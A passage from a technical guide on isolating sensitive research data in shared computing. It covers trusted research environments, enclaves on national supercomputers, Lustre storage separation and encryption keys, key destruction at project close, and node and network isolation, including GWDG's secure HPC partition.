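Some work needs more than a single server, so EPCC also runs a large-memory computing system with a parallel file system, and a GPU cluster. Tenants share both systems, which are outside the private zones but inside the wider TRE, and EPCC acknowledges that using them brings "added risk". A tenant can keep a small study of rare diseases entirely in its own zone and send only an image-analysis project to the shared GPUs. This is a sensible compromise because the tenant takes the extra risk only for projects that need the extra computing power.

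ETH Zurich reached a similar design after starting with an ordinary high-performance cluster. *Leonhard Med, a trusted research environment for processing sensitive research data* (Okoniewski, Wiegand and colleagues) describes a national platform that ETH first released in 2017. Early users wanted something close to the clusters they knew, because they developed their genomics software on public data and then moved the software to the secure system. Later users also wanted to run web applications and data management software, but a cluster that only runs queued jobs handles these badly. In 2023 ETH rebuilt Leonhard Med as a private cloud that creates virtual machines on ETH's own hardware.

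Researchers at any Swiss academic institution can use the platform. A research group buys a share of the computing and storage, typically for one or four years, and receives a tenant. The network separates an isolated tenant's data, users and computing from those of other tenants. In a shared tenant, only file permissions separate one group's data from another's. ETH assigns isolated tenants a higher level on an international security scale. The hardware is in a locked room that only authorised staff can enter, except in an emergency.

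ETH staff run the cloud software and give tenants no access to its controls, because anyone who gained control of it could probably reach every tenant. Okoniewski and colleagues say the platform required significant investment and needs a permanent team, but they give no figures. A national health data programme can fund and staff such a platform, but a university with six sensitive projects probably cannot.

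### Enclaves on national supercomputers

Some projects need more processors than any campus enclave has. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, runs Frontier, a supercomputer with 9,856 nodes of four GPUs each. OLCF's CITADEL security framework lets approved projects use it for health records, ITAR data and other protected information. The laboratory first designed CITADEL for the Department of Veterans Affairs' Million Veteran Program, which links genomes to health records. OLCF's *NCCS introduces CITADEL security framework* (2021) announced it for Frontier's predecessor, Summit.

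OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, the user documentation, explains how a protected job runs:

1. The user connects from an approved internet address to a login node reserved for protected work. Her username exists only for that project, so if she belongs to three projects she has three usernames and three home directories.
2. She submits the job to a special queue.
3. The system restarts the nodes with a software image that restricts connections and mounts only the protected file system.
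4. The job runs without internet access.
5. The nodes restart again, which clears any data left in memory, and ordinary jobs can then use them.

The enclave's storage and login nodes are permanent, but its compute nodes belong to it only while a job runs. In OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025), a storage engineer explains that this lets the laboratory run large jobs instead of maintaining a very small, completely separate enclave. The protected file system grew from 18 to 32 petabytes in August 2025. That December, two research efforts at OLCF were using protected patient data on Frontier: the Million Veteran Program, and a project with the National Cancer Institute that trains language models to classify pathology reports.

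An outside body has accredited the framework, but two efforts are little evidence of how well it would work with dozens of competing projects. The design also relies heavily on the systems that restart the nodes and choose their software. An intruder who controlled those systems might be able to give a protected job a tampered image, so the systems must be inside the boundary even though they also serve the open machine.

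The lack of internet access is inconvenient for researchers using software that downloads other packages as it installs. OLCF can give these researchers a partner project on the open side of Frontier, where they build the software in a directory that protected jobs can read but not change. Protected jobs can then use the software without being able to send patient data out through that directory.

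### Extending a British TRE onto a supercomputer

At Oak Ridge, one laboratory runs both the supercomputer and the enclave. In Britain, different organisations usually run the TREs and the AI supercomputers. The two supercomputers involved are Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia processors, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel GPUs (*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). Hospitals and other data owners already trust particular TREs, and would be slow to approve a new one run by a supercomputing centre.

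FRIDGE, a project led by the Alan Turing Institute, extends an existing TRE onto the supercomputer. *FRIDGE* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes three steps. The supercomputer's host first isolates a group of computers from the internet and the rest of the machine, and hands control of them to the TRE. The TRE's staff then configure them as part of their own environment, and connect them to the existing TRE through a secure tunnel so that each part can communicate only with the other.

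The team also considered installing a complete TRE on the supercomputer. According to DARE UK (2026), the programme that funded the work, the team chose the smaller "satellite" because it needs fewer resources and less new governance. The data owner can keep its existing approval process and mainly has to judge how responsibilities are divided between the TRE and the host. However, FRIDGE cannot stop a host from breaking the hosting agreement and looking inside the satellite, which O'Reilly says may rule out highly sensitive data. His team is now testing whether confidential computing, which uses processor features to keep a program's memory encrypted, could prevent this.

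K8TRE is a related project for organisations that need a whole TRE. *K8TRE and FRIDGE* (Harding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as open-source software that can run on public or private clouds. Like FRIDGE, it uses Kubernetes, a system for running packaged software across many computers. With K8TRE, one organisation controls both the TRE and the infrastructure beneath it, whereas FRIDGE divides that control between the TRE and the supercomputer's host. An organisation can also run K8TRE locally and send its largest jobs to a FRIDGE satellite. Several institutions are deploying K8TRE in production.

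FRIDGE is less mature. DARE UK reports that it received £399,999 for work between March 2025 and March 2026, and the team got it running on both supercomputers. In July 2026 it was still moving towards production. A follow-on project with £487,300 of funding will connect TREs at the Turing and King's College London to the two machines, for studies of heart images, breast cancer samples and brain scans. The project runs until March 2027, when the *DARE UK Real-world Research Exemplar Programme (Grant)* ends.

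Some of the remaining problems are administrative. O'Reilly's list includes keeping a single shared copy of each large dataset up to date, enforcing each data provider's access rules, fitting into the government's process for allocating computer time, and finding a way to serve researchers who have no TRE of their own. DARE UK's six early projects similarly found that governance, policy and coordination, as well as technology, were holding back wider use. A university planning a project for early 2027 should not depend on FRIDGE yet.

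### Matching the design to the work

The table compares the designs. The lead times for on-site systems and the cost ratio for cloud computing come from CASC. The staffing needs and likely first failures are judgements based on the cases above, since operators rarely publish either.

| Design | Data it suits | GPU work | Lead time | Staff | Running cost | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
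| Retrofitted HIPAA environment | Health records, NIH genomes | Whatever it already has | Less than for a new system | Existing team, plus compliance work | Usually moderate | A control that the old design cannot meet |
| Whole shared cluster, as at SDSC | NIH genomes | Good | Depends on how much needs changing | Cluster team and security office | Spread over many users | Separation between jobs, if someone gains root |
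| Separate cluster, such as Weber | Export-controlled data, CUI | Only if the university buys GPUs | At least a year | Administrators who meet the data's rules | Steady, but high for a large system | Capacity, when a group needs a big job |
| Private zones, as at EPCC and ETH Zurich | Health data from many owners | Good, on shared or rented nodes | At least a year | Permanent platform team | High fixed cost, shared by tenants | A service on which all tenants depend |
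| Commercial cloud, such as SURE | Documents, modest analyses, defence CUI | Available but expensive | Short for the machines, longer for compliance | Fewer hardware staff, same compliance work | Three to eight times on-site for heavy computing | The budget, or the loss of a key employee |
| Part of a national supercomputer | Very large protected datasets | Excellent | Depends on approval, and FRIDGE is not yet in production | Mostly the host's, plus the TRE's for FRIDGE | Mostly the host's | Trust in the host, or access to computer time |

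The heart disease study from the previous section fits the first row if the university already has a HIPAA environment. If it doesn't, building one for a professor and a postdoc would be hard to justify. NIH would let them analyse the genomes in the repository's own environment, but the hospital would have to agree to send its records there too, and it might refuse. They could also pay for space in another university's enclave, as some CASC members do. The professor would then have to check that both data suppliers accept the host, and allow time for the contract.

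A missile project under ITAR at the same university needs something closer to Weber. It may not need much computing power, but every administrator who can read its data must be a US person. That is easier to arrange for the staff who run six nodes in a shipping container than for the staff of an entire campus cluster.

### One large enclave or many small ones

A university with several sensitive projects also has to decide how many enclaves to run. The main argument for a single large one is that it reduces maintenance, since every boundary needs a system security plan, patches, log reviews, user training and someone who understands how it all fits together. CASC says that fully isolated systems for defence work can cost millions of dollars a year in hardware, networking, storage and staff, and a second isolated system repeats much of that cost. A university can also afford better staff and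 equipment for a large enclave than for a small one. DeLong and colleagues report that Duke University's Protected Network supported about 200 research projects and groups between 2011 and 2017, using virtual machines and authorisation groups to isolate their data within one environment.

The case for many small enclaves is that a breach of one exposes less data. Suppose a university has 40 sensitive projects, and each enclave has a 2 per cent chance each year of a breach that exposes everything inside it. The expected number of exposed projects is 0.8 a year whether the university runs one enclave (0.02 × 40) or ten enclaves of four projects each (10 × 0.02 × 4).

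Splitting the enclave therefore makes breaches more frequent but smaller, without reducing the average loss. If the ten enclaves fail independently, the chance of at least one breach in a year rises from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent, but each breach exposes four projects instead of 40. If the same staff must look after all ten and the risk for each rises to 4 per cent as a result, the average loss doubles to 1.6 projects a year.

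Avoiding the worst case may still be worth that price, because a university that exposed 40 projects at once could lose the confidence of every hospital and agency that supplies it with data. But small enclaves limit the damage only if they are independent. One intruder may be able to break into ten enclaves if they all have the same administrators, login system and unpatched version of Linux.

Most universities are better off with one enclave that has strong divisions between projects, like EPCC's zones or ETH Zurich's isolated tenants. A second enclave is worth its cost when a dataset comes with a rule that would otherwise apply to everyone. ITAR, with its limits on administrators, is the clearest example. Defence contracts under CMMC may be another, since the assessor has much less to examine in a small separate system.

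## Isolating storage project by project

A university that keeps many projects in one enclave needs to keep their storage separate. It has five main ways to do this and usually combines several. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. It has separate entries for root access on an unrelated compute node and root access on a storage server, because an intruder can do different things from each.

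| Method | Careless member | Another cluster user | Root on an unrelated node | Root on a storage server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group permissions and access lists | Not stopped | Stopped if members set permissions correctly | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Separate volume in the shared file system | Stopped only where the volume's settings cover the mistake | Stopped if members set permissions correctly | Not stopped | Not stopped |
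| Mounting only the project's directory | A wrong permission exposes files only on the project's own nodes | Stopped | Stopped if the servers check a key or the network prevents forged addresses | Not stopped |
| Separate file system | A wrong permission exposes files only on machines that mount it | Stopped | Stopped if the node cannot reach it | Stopped only on servers outside it |
| Encryption with a project key | Not stopped from copying files out | Stopped, except on a node that holds the key | Cannot read contents, but may be able to delete files | Cannot read contents, but can see sizes and dates |

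None of the five protects data from root on a node where the project's own job is running, because the job has to read the files.

### Permissions and separate volumes

On the University of Florida's shared cluster, each regulated project has its own user group and its own storage. Under the university's *Procedures for Regulated Data on HiPerGator*, staff can add someone to a project's group only if that person appears in the project's approval documents and has signed the rules of behaviour. Regulated projects may share a processor allocation with unregulated work, but not storage. The university also excludes these directories from the service that lets desktop computers mount cluster storage, because mounting them would make it easy to copy files out.

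Membership lists go out of date, so the University of Florida sends each professor a list of the project's users every quarter. According to its *Procedures for All Regulated Data Projects*, staff limit access to the storage if the professor does not reply within three weeks, and block it after a month. This is an easy way to catch former students who still belong to the group, but it does not stop a current member from opening a directory to everyone.

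A separate volume lets staff set special rules for one kind of data. The Minnesota Supercomputing Institute tried this for dbGaP genomes, which as many as 40 groups at the university were using. *From Bare Metal to Virtual* (Bollig and Wilgenbusch, 2018) describes a volume called "single_copy" on the institute's main storage system, which held 4 petabytes and served every machine. Staff turned off snapshots on that volume. Snapshots record the files at one moment so that users can recover deleted files.

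The volume was still part of the same directory tree as everyone else's files. A user could copy genomes to another volume by mistake, and an automatic snapshot would then preserve them. Staff would have had to purge the main system's snapshots to remove that copy, including ones that unrelated projects relied on. A user could also open the permissions and make the genomes visible on every service that shared the storage. Bollig and Wilgenbusch present these as risks and do not report a leak. The institute trained users to avoid these risks, but concluded that training took too much staff effort to be more than a stopgap.

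### Mounting only the project's directory

With subtree mounting, the storage servers offer a project's nodes only that project's directory, which looks to users like a complete file system.

Lustre does this with nodemaps. A nodemap is a group of network addresses with access rules attached. The Sanger Institute's *Lustre for OpenStack* (2021) gives the example of a range of addresses that can mount only the directory "project25", with every access recorded under one user number. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) sets out the procedure for Lustre 2.17, in which each project or customer is a "tenant":

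1. Administrators create a nodemap for the storage network and let only its members mount the full directory tree. They set the default nodemap to refuse all other machines.
2. They create a nodemap for the tenant, with the addresses of its nodes, the directory it may mount and a range of user numbers.
3. They create the directory, give it to the tenant's local administrator and set a limit on its size.
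4. They put the tenant's nodes on a separate virtual network and give the storage servers addresses on it.
5. When a node asks to mount the file system, the servers look up its address and present only the tenant's directory.

Giving each tenant its own range of user numbers adds a second barrier. Linux identifies users by number, and root is always 0. In the Lustre Collective's example, the servers add 100,000 to each number from the first tenant and 200,000 to each number from the second, so user 1,000 becomes 101,000 for the first tenant and 201,000 for the second. Root on the first tenant's nodes becomes user 100,000, who owns only that tenant's directory. Administrators can also limit which Lustre commands a tenant's root may use (Ihara, *Secure Namespace Isolation*, 2023).

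This set-up is easy to misconfigure. The Lustre Collective's sample commands limit a tenant to 300 gigabytes, although the accompanying plan gives it 300 terabytes. Users would soon notice that error but might never notice an address range that was too wide. Staff should therefore test each new project by trying to mount it from a node that should not have access.

Isolation also depends on node addresses being genuine. On an academic cluster, an attacker who gains root on an ordinary node may try to pass it off as one of the project's. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, says an address can be trusted if users do not have root on the nodes or if the servers use strong authentication, through Kerberos or a shared secret key. With a shared key, the server finds the tenant from the node's address and then checks the node's message against that tenant's key. A node with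 a forged address fails this check because it has the wrong key.

Buisson also describes a newer method that identifies nodes by key alone. Administrators currently must edit the address ranges whenever a node joins or leaves a project, which is awkward if the scheduler reassigns nodes several times a day. With the newer method, they would only install or remove a key. To end a project's access, they would unload its key from all the servers and delete its nodemap. The Lustre Collective lists the method among the improvements for version 2.18 and later. In version 2.17, a node can belong to only one tenant, so two projects with separate directories cannot share it.

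Some systems enforce a similar restriction less securely, on the client, meaning the machine that mounts the storage. IBM Storage Scale does this when it limits which parts of a file system a remote cluster can see. The technical blog post *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants* warns that a rogue client could override this limit, and recommends a separate encryption key for each remote cluster. Containers have a related problem when every node mounts the whole file system, because the separation then depends entirely on the container software showing each job only one directory.

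### A separate file system

Minnesota abandoned the special volume and built Stratus, a private cloud with its own storage. Users reach it through a web interface or a single login server, both with two-factor authentication, and they cannot connect to virtual machines in other projects. Because Stratus does not share the main directory tree, a user who types the wrong path can no longer leave genome data in someone else's snapshots.

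The institute had bought roughly 100 terabytes of usable object storage, but one test user arrived with 120 terabytes of dbGaP data. The institute delayed the launch to add five storage nodes and planned for about 400 terabytes. On the first day of service, another group asked for 20 terabytes of ordinary disk volumes, a tenth of the system's usable capacity. At the rates for the 2018 financial year, that much volume storage would have cost about $3,361 a year, including the basic subscription with 16 virtual processors. The rates covered hardware and support staff but applied only within the university.

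Stratus separates a class of data from the rest of the institute. A university can go further and give each project its own file system. The Lustre Collective says this design provides strong isolation of both data and performance, but needs much more infrastructure and makes capacity harder to change. DeLong and colleagues report the same tradeoff on a small scale at Duke, where one project needed a type of disk connection that the shared storage could not isolate. Duke gave the project dedicated hardware, which then limited its ability to resize its storage.

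A separate file system is therefore worth considering for a few large projects with strict terms, or for a group of projects under the same rules. Storage administrators can still read everything on it.

### Encryption with a project key

Encryption removes that ability only if the storage servers do not have the key. DeLong and colleagues do not consider encrypting stored data particularly effective on its own. That is a fair view of systems whose servers decrypt files for anyone with permission, since encryption there mainly protects the data on stolen disks.

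Lustre can instead encrypt files on the compute node. Whamcloud's *Lustre Client Encryption* (2024) dates the feature to version 2.14. Buisson's *documentation for client-side encryption* (2020) explains the design, which relies on fscrypt, an encryption library in the Linux kernel.

A project has a random master key of up to 64 bytes. Someone loads it into the kernel of a node and sets an encryption policy on a directory, and everything that users later create there inherits the policy. For each new file, the node generates a random 16-byte number, called a nonce, and stores it with the file. It then calculates a key for that file alone:

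file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, nonce)

HKDF-SHA512 is a standard one-way function for deriving keys, so anyone who steals a file key can read that file but cannot compute the master key from it. The node encrypts the contents in blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and sends only the encrypted blocks to the servers. The servers never receive a key, so even an intruder who can read all of a server's memory cannot recover the contents.

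Without the key, that intruder can still read file sizes, permissions and timestamps, and a directory with 2,000 files of similar size may reveal how many patients a study has. The intruder can also delete files, so encryption does not replace backups. It also makes backups harder to run, because a program on Linux cannot open an encrypted file without the key, even to copy the scrambled contents. Buisson (2024) notes in *Lustre Client Encryption* that a backup may therefore involve making a clear-text copy. The backup machine then belongs inside the enclave's boundary, and its copies need to be encrypted separately.

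Ceph, the storage software behind Stratus, has a similar feature in its development version, with the same restriction on backups. It ties a directory's snapshots to the original, so locking the directory or any snapshot locks them all. But snapshot names stay readable, so staff should not name a patient group or sponsor in them.

Encryption stops protecting data on a compute node once the node receives the key. The node keeps decrypted file contents in memory for speed, so ordinary permissions have to keep other users on the same node from reading them. Root, or anyone who exploits a kernel flaw, can take every key in use. An administrator could also alter a node in advance so that it records the next key it receives.

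Removing the encryption key when a job ends only partly protects a project's files. Linux wipes the master key from its own memory and tries to lock the files again, but it cannot wipe the keys of files still open or copies of the master key that other programs have made. It also frees the memory that held decrypted contents without necessarily erasing it. A careful operator therefore stops the job's programs, removes the key and restarts the node before another project uses it.

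### Who holds the key

The simplest arrangement is to give the master key to the project's members, but then the key has to be replaced when one of them leaves. The Linux library does not support changing a master key in place, so the team would have to copy all its files into a new directory under a new key. For 20 terabytes, at 1 gigabyte a second, that takes about five and a half hours and needs another 20 terabytes of space. A better arrangement is a key service that loads the master key onto a node when an approved job starts, without revealing it to members. Someone other than the cluster's administrators should run the service, because otherwise the same people control both the files and the key.

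Florida's separate enclave, HiPerGator-RV, runs on Tera Insights' tiCrypt software and gives keys to individual users instead. According to the University of Florida's *HiPerGator-RV Security Overview*, each new user receives a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt data for her with the public key, but only the private key, which she keeps on her own computer, can decrypt it. The University of Maryland's tiCrypt manual describes the same principle for uploads, with the user's browser encrypting each file in pieces before sending it to the server.

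Each file or virtual drive has its own key, which the system encrypts with the owner's public key. When the owner shares a file with a colleague, her private key decrypts the file key, and the system encrypts that key again for both of them. The file itself does not change. An administrator on an ordinary cluster can open a file or grant access to it with one command, but here he can do neither because he cannot decrypt the file key.

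The drawback is that people can lose data permanently. A user who forgets her password may wait two weeks to regain access, and Florida says it is often easier to delete her account, along with everything only she owned. If a drive's only owner leaves, even the professor in charge cannot recover the drive. Every drive therefore needs at least two owners from its first day.

Florida also keeps a copy of most users' private keys on its servers, mainly to comply with court orders, though it describes recovering them as complex and slow. This weakens the claim that administrators cannot read the data, since someone at the university can presumably reach those copies. A data supplier should ask who can access the copies and whether one person can do it alone.

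Users analyze data in virtual machines, where the drives must be unlocked. When several people share a machine, its operating system controls who can read which files, just as on a cluster. TiCrypt therefore protects data best from storage administrators and other projects, and less well from an intruder inside a running machine.

### Copies outside the project volume

Backups last longer than most researchers expect. The University of Florida's *HiPerGator-RV Data Management* explains that the enclave copies its main store to a second system at 1 am every day, and also to tape, with a copy off site. It keeps successive versions for 90 days and the last version for a year after the user deletes the file. By default, Windows drives also keep old versions of changed files on the drive itself. These copies protect against accidents, but staff should compare the retention periods with the agreement's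 terms on destruction before any data arrive.

Data in caches and scratch space needs an expiry date, because people rarely think of these places as storage. Stratus automatically deletes data from its dbGaP cache after at most 60 days, which saves space and removes copies that users have forgotten. Scratch space on a shared file system needs the same kind of limit, unless the enclave gives each project a scratch directory inside that project's encrypted volume. The controls on computation should cover temporary files on the compute nodes.

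Container images and job logs are easier to miss. A student may build a table of patients into a container image so her program always finds it, then upload the image to a registry that the whole campus can read. Slurm normally writes a job's printed output to the directory where the user submitted the job. If she submits from her home directory and the program prints the first ten rows of a table to check that it loaded, ten patients' records end up outside the project volume. The enclave should give users a separate home directory for each project, as Oak Ridge does, and keep a private registry for images.

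Moving a file from an ordinary Lustre directory into an encrypted one creates a new encrypted file and deletes the original, but the unencrypted contents may remain recoverable on the disk. Staff should therefore set up the encrypted directory first and download the data straight into it.

### Destroying the data and the keys

To close a project at Florida, its data manager deletes all the files, then staff remove the top-level folders at the manager's request and record the closing date. This gives the university a clear record of who did what, but deleting the folders does not remove older copies from tape. If nobody closes a project and payments for its storage stop, Florida treats it as abandoned and tries to reach the professor before applying its normal removal policy.

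Destroying an encryption key makes many copies of the data unreadable at once. Kiseki's *Encryption Model*, which describes an open-source storage system, uses the term "crypto-shred" for destroying a tenant's key so that nobody can read any of the data under it. Copies that the key does not protect, such as a clear-text backup or a table that someone copied to another directory, remain readable.

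The key may have copies too. According to the documentation for a key vault in TYPO3, a website management system, an administrator must destroy every backup of a key file and any snapshots that contain it. Where users hold their own keys, as in tiCrypt, a researcher's private key may also open her other projects, so the university cannot simply destroy it when one project ends. It has to find and delete the project's encrypted file keys and their backups.

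### A 20-terabyte project from start to finish

Suppose a professor, two postdocs, a doctoral student and a data manager have approval to use 15 terabytes of dbGaP genomes. They expect to create up to 5 terabytes of working files. The project runs from 1 March 2027 to 31 August 2028, and the university reserves four Lustre nodes for it. The set-up could go as follows:

1. The professor files the approvals, the five names, the end date and a deletion plan. The university asks NIH in writing whether destroying the key is enough for encrypted backups that have not yet expired.
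2. Administrators create an empty directory with a 20-terabyte limit and a nodemap for the four nodes. They install a shared key, so that the servers do not rely on addresses alone.
3. The security office's key service generates a master key for encrypting the files. The office locks one recovery copy in a safe.
4. The data manager sets the encryption policy on the empty directory and only then downloads the genomes.
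5. Staff turn off snapshots. The team can download the genomes again, so it backs up only its working files. One of the project's nodes encrypts them with a separate backup key before sending them to tape.
6. Staff try to mount the directory from an unrelated node, which should fail. They also check that the project's nodes show no other project and that the storage servers hold only encrypted contents. They save the results.

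In March 2028 one of the postdocs takes a job elsewhere. The data manager removes her account that day and tells NIH's approving official at the university. Since she never held the master key, the team does not need to re-encrypt anything.

In August the team sends its results through output checking and stops all jobs. Staff then delete the remaining copies. They can destroy the master key before deleting the files, because Linux allows deletion without the key.

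| What remains | Action at the close | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Files in home directories, scratch space, images and logs | Members search for them and delete them | Search results and a signed statement from each member |
| Master key | Remove it from the four nodes and restart them, then destroy the copies in the key service, its backups and the safe | The key's identifier, the service's log and two witnesses' signatures |
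| Project directory | Try to open a file, then delete everything | The "no key" error and a record of the deletion |
| Backup tapes | Destroy the backup key and let the tapes expire | The key record, followed by the expiry report |
| Access to the servers | Unload the shared key and delete the nodemap | A failed attempt to mount from a former project node |

Lustre derives a 16-byte identifier from each master key and stores it unencrypted, so the university can record exactly which key it destroyed without revealing the key. If the tape system keeps the last version of a deleted file for a year, as Florida's does, the final tapes expire on 31 August 2029, and the university should keep the record open until then.

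The "no key" error proves only that one node no longer has the key. No test can show that nobody kept another copy, so the supplier has to rely on the log of every copy made since March 2027. That log will be much more convincing if it lists one key service and one safe than if it lists five researchers' laptops.

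## Isolating computation and the network

While a project's job runs, the compute node holds both the encryption key and the decrypted data, so the data's security depends on who else can use the node, who can become root on it, and which machines can reach it over the network.

### What two jobs on one node share

Suppose a job that analyses hospital records runs on the same node as a chemistry student's simulation. The scheduler gives each job its own processor cores and a share of the memory, but both use the same Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls which memory each program can read. If the kernel has a flaw like those of spring 2026, the student, or someone who has stolen her password, can read the hospital records while the other job is processing them.

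Other shared parts of the node can leak information without any such flaw.

| Shared part | What another user may learn | Usual separation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of running programs | Program names and command lines | A Linux setting that hides other users' programs | Root still sees everything |
| Temporary directories | File names, and contents if permissions are loose | A private directory for each job | Files that the job writes elsewhere on the local disk |
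| GPU memory | Data from the previous job | Resetting the GPU or overwriting its memory between jobs | A reset that fails unnoticed |
| Kernel | Everything on the node, if an exploit works | One user or project per node at a time | An intruder who stays on the node after his job ends |

Slurm can create a new directory when a job starts and make it appear to that job as /tmp, where most programs put their temporary files. Another job sees a different /tmp, so it cannot even read the file names. Slurm deletes the directory when the job ends. The enclave should do the same for /dev/shm, an in-memory directory that programs often use to exchange data quickly.

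Hiding the list of running programs takes one setting on each node and can help protect against undiscovered flaws. Prout and colleagues report that the setting was already protecting Lincoln Laboratory's systems when a 2020 Slurm vulnerability became public. Support staff sometimes need to see which user is overloading a node, so the laboratory wrote a tool that lifts the restriction for people on an approved list without giving them root access.

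The scheduler can also run a clean-up script after every job. On a node that handles controlled data, the script should clear the GPUs as well as the job's leftover programs, files and keys. If a GPU fails to reset, the script should take the node out of service.

### What whole-node allocation costs

Even with these measures, the two jobs share a kernel. The simplest remedy is to reserve each node for one job, user or project at a time. Under SATRE, a British specification for TREs, operators should also segregate shared computing. Reserving a GPU node can waste much of its capacity, because many jobs need only one GPU.

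Suppose a cluster has ten nodes with eight GPUs each. Six researchers, three on each of two projects, submit four jobs each. Every job needs one GPU for ten hours, so the 24 jobs need 240 GPU-hours.

| Who may share a node | Most nodes in use at once | Time to finish | GPU-hours reserved | Share of reserved GPU time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3 | 10 hours | 240 | 100% |
| Members of one project | 4 | 10 hours | 320 | 75% |
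| Jobs of one user | 6 | 10 hours | 480 | 50% |
| Nobody | 10 | 30 hours | 1,920 | 12.5% |

If the centre charges $2 per reserved GPU-hour, switching from unrestricted node sharing to none raises the bill from $480 to $3,840. The last jobs also finish 20 hours later.

Lincoln Laboratory lets jobs share a node only if they belong to the same user. Prout and colleagues explain that reserving a node for each job wastes too much capacity when a user runs many small jobs, such as one simulation with hundreds of different settings. The policy also makes the cluster more reliable, because a job that exceeds the node's memory can bring down every job there, and all of those jobs now belong to the same user.

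An enclave needs a rule for researchers who belong to two projects, because one person's jobs for both could otherwise run on the same node. Oak Ridge solves this by giving each researcher a separate username for each project. Allocating nodes by project wastes less capacity than allocating them by user, and it is reasonable where every project member is approved for the same data.

A centre with many one-GPU jobs could instead run each job in its own virtual machine, with its own kernel and one of the eight GPUs, so that all the GPUs can work at once. But the projects then depend on the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, and the centre still has to clear each GPU before another project uses it.

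### Hardening the whole cluster

Lincoln Laboratory applies its protections to every user instead of building a separate area for sensitive work. Prout and colleagues observe that nearly everyone on a research cluster writes code, though few users are software specialists. Much of this code is a first attempt with bugs and no security. The laboratory tries to make the cluster safe for running insecure code rather than rely on training users and repairing the software they depend on, because new students arrive every autumn and nobody can maintain a special version of every package.

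Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, note that clusters traditionally let users connect freely between nodes over the internal network and leave each program to check who is connecting. Many programs do not check. An ordinary firewall is little help because it filters traffic by address, port and protocol, and has no rule for a program that a user has just written.

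The laboratory's firewall checks who is running the program at each end of a connection and allows the connection if it is the same user. It blocks other connections unless a project group has chosen to allow them among its members. The firewall is part of the operating system, so it works even when neither the programmer nor the user has thought about security. Users can sign in only to compute nodes where they have a job running.

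These protections work well against careless users and curious neighbours. Prout and colleagues argue that older methods, which divide a cluster into a few large zones, do not scale to thousands of users and project groups. One commercial storage product of that kind is no longer sold. But the nodes enforce most of Lincoln Laboratory's rules. An intruder with root on a node can switch those rules off there, so a supplier worried mainly about a stolen administrator account needs stronger protection.

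Other centres have been slow to copy such work. Guo (2024), in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, attributes this to the complexity of the systems, their differing compliance requirements, and institutions that work in isolation or cannot share sensitive details. NIST has responded with SP 800-223 and SP 800-234. The first, which is the source of the four zones used in the first section, provides a common vocabulary, a threat analysis and general recommendations. The second is a security overlay, which adapts an existing set of controls to a particular kind of system.

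According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, the overlay appeared as a draft on 1 May 2025 and in final form on 4 May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from the Moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and add guidance for 60 of its controls. The contributors include staff from Lincoln Laboratory, the University of Florida and several national laboratories, so people who run such machines have shaped the overlay.

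A university can use the overlay to explain to an assessor why a control looks different on a cluster. But the overlay is only guidance, and following it does not replace compliance with SP 800-171 where a contract or an NIH agreement requires it.

### A partition for a compromised cluster

GWDG, a research computing centre in Göttingen, designed a secure partition on the assumption that an intruder already has root elsewhere on the cluster. *A Secure Workflow for Shared HPC Systems* (Nolte, Sarmiento Sabater and colleagues, 2022) described a version for single-node jobs. *Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher and colleagues, 2023) extended it to jobs that use several nodes.

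In their threat model, the intruder controls a login node or an ordinary compute node. He can read every file the node mounts, submit jobs under anyone's username, enter nodes the scheduler has reserved for others, and alter shared software. He may also try to send false instructions to the network switches.

The design assumes that two machines remain safe. One is the researcher's own computer, where the data start out unencrypted. The other is the image server, which supplies the operating system that nodes load when they start. GWDG keeps the image server in the most protected part of the management network, and in the 2023 version even the ordinary administration machines cannot log in to it.

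A job runs as follows:

1. On her own computer, the researcher encrypts her data, her job script and a container with her software. She also signs the script.
2. She uploads the encrypted files to the ordinary parallel file system and sends the keys to a separate key server.
3. She submits the encrypted script to Slurm.
4. Slurm starts the job on a secure node. An intruder using her name could get this far, because Slurm checks only the username.
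5. The node checks her signature before it runs anything she has supplied.
6. It decrypts the script with a private key that exists only on the secure nodes and the image server.
7. The script contains a single-use token, which the node exchanges for the data keys. The key server releases keys only to the addresses of secure nodes.
8. The node decrypts the data and runs the container, which can save results only in an encrypted file. When the job ends, the node closes the files and deletes the keys.

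The single-use token also helps staff detect theft. If a thief has already used it, the researcher's job cannot get its keys and fails, so staff know to investigate.

This protection makes the nodes harder to use. Nobody can sign in to a secure node, so researchers cannot watch their programs run or fix them partway through. GWDG also turns off its usual monitoring on these nodes and does not allow the cluster's shared software, because an intruder may have altered it.

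#### Partitioning the interconnect

The parts of a job running on several nodes exchange data constantly, usually through a standard called MPI. MPI traffic is normally unencrypted. Encrypting it would delay every message, and even a small delay can slow a large job considerably. GWDG therefore separates the secure nodes on the interconnect, the fast network between nodes.

Its Omni-Path network uses partition keys, which label groups of nodes but do not encrypt anything. The switch blocks packets sent to a node that lacks the right label. Only the fabric manager, the program that configures the network, can change the labels. An intruder with root on an ordinary node therefore cannot move that node into the secure partition without also reaching the fabric manager.

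Open and secure nodes are harder to isolate from each other because both need the storage servers. GWDG planned to let each group reach the storage servers but not the other group. Its fabric manager could not yet do this, so the centre used a less flexible workaround that, according to Nolte and colleagues, gave the same protection. An intruder on a storage server could still reach the secure nodes, so the storage servers need nearly as much protection as the fabric manager.

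One of the job's processes fetches the data keys and passes them to the others inside the partition. Administrators can move a node between open and secure use with a script that changes the scheduler, network and key server settings and then restarts the node. This lets the centre resize the partition to meet demand without buying separate hardware.

#### Measured overhead

The time the secure workflow adds depends heavily on how much data a job reads and writes.

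| Test | Ordinary workflow | Secure workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up and clean-up | No extra time | 6.63 seconds more per job |
| Continuous writing from one node | 2.8 GiB per second | 0.6 GiB per second |
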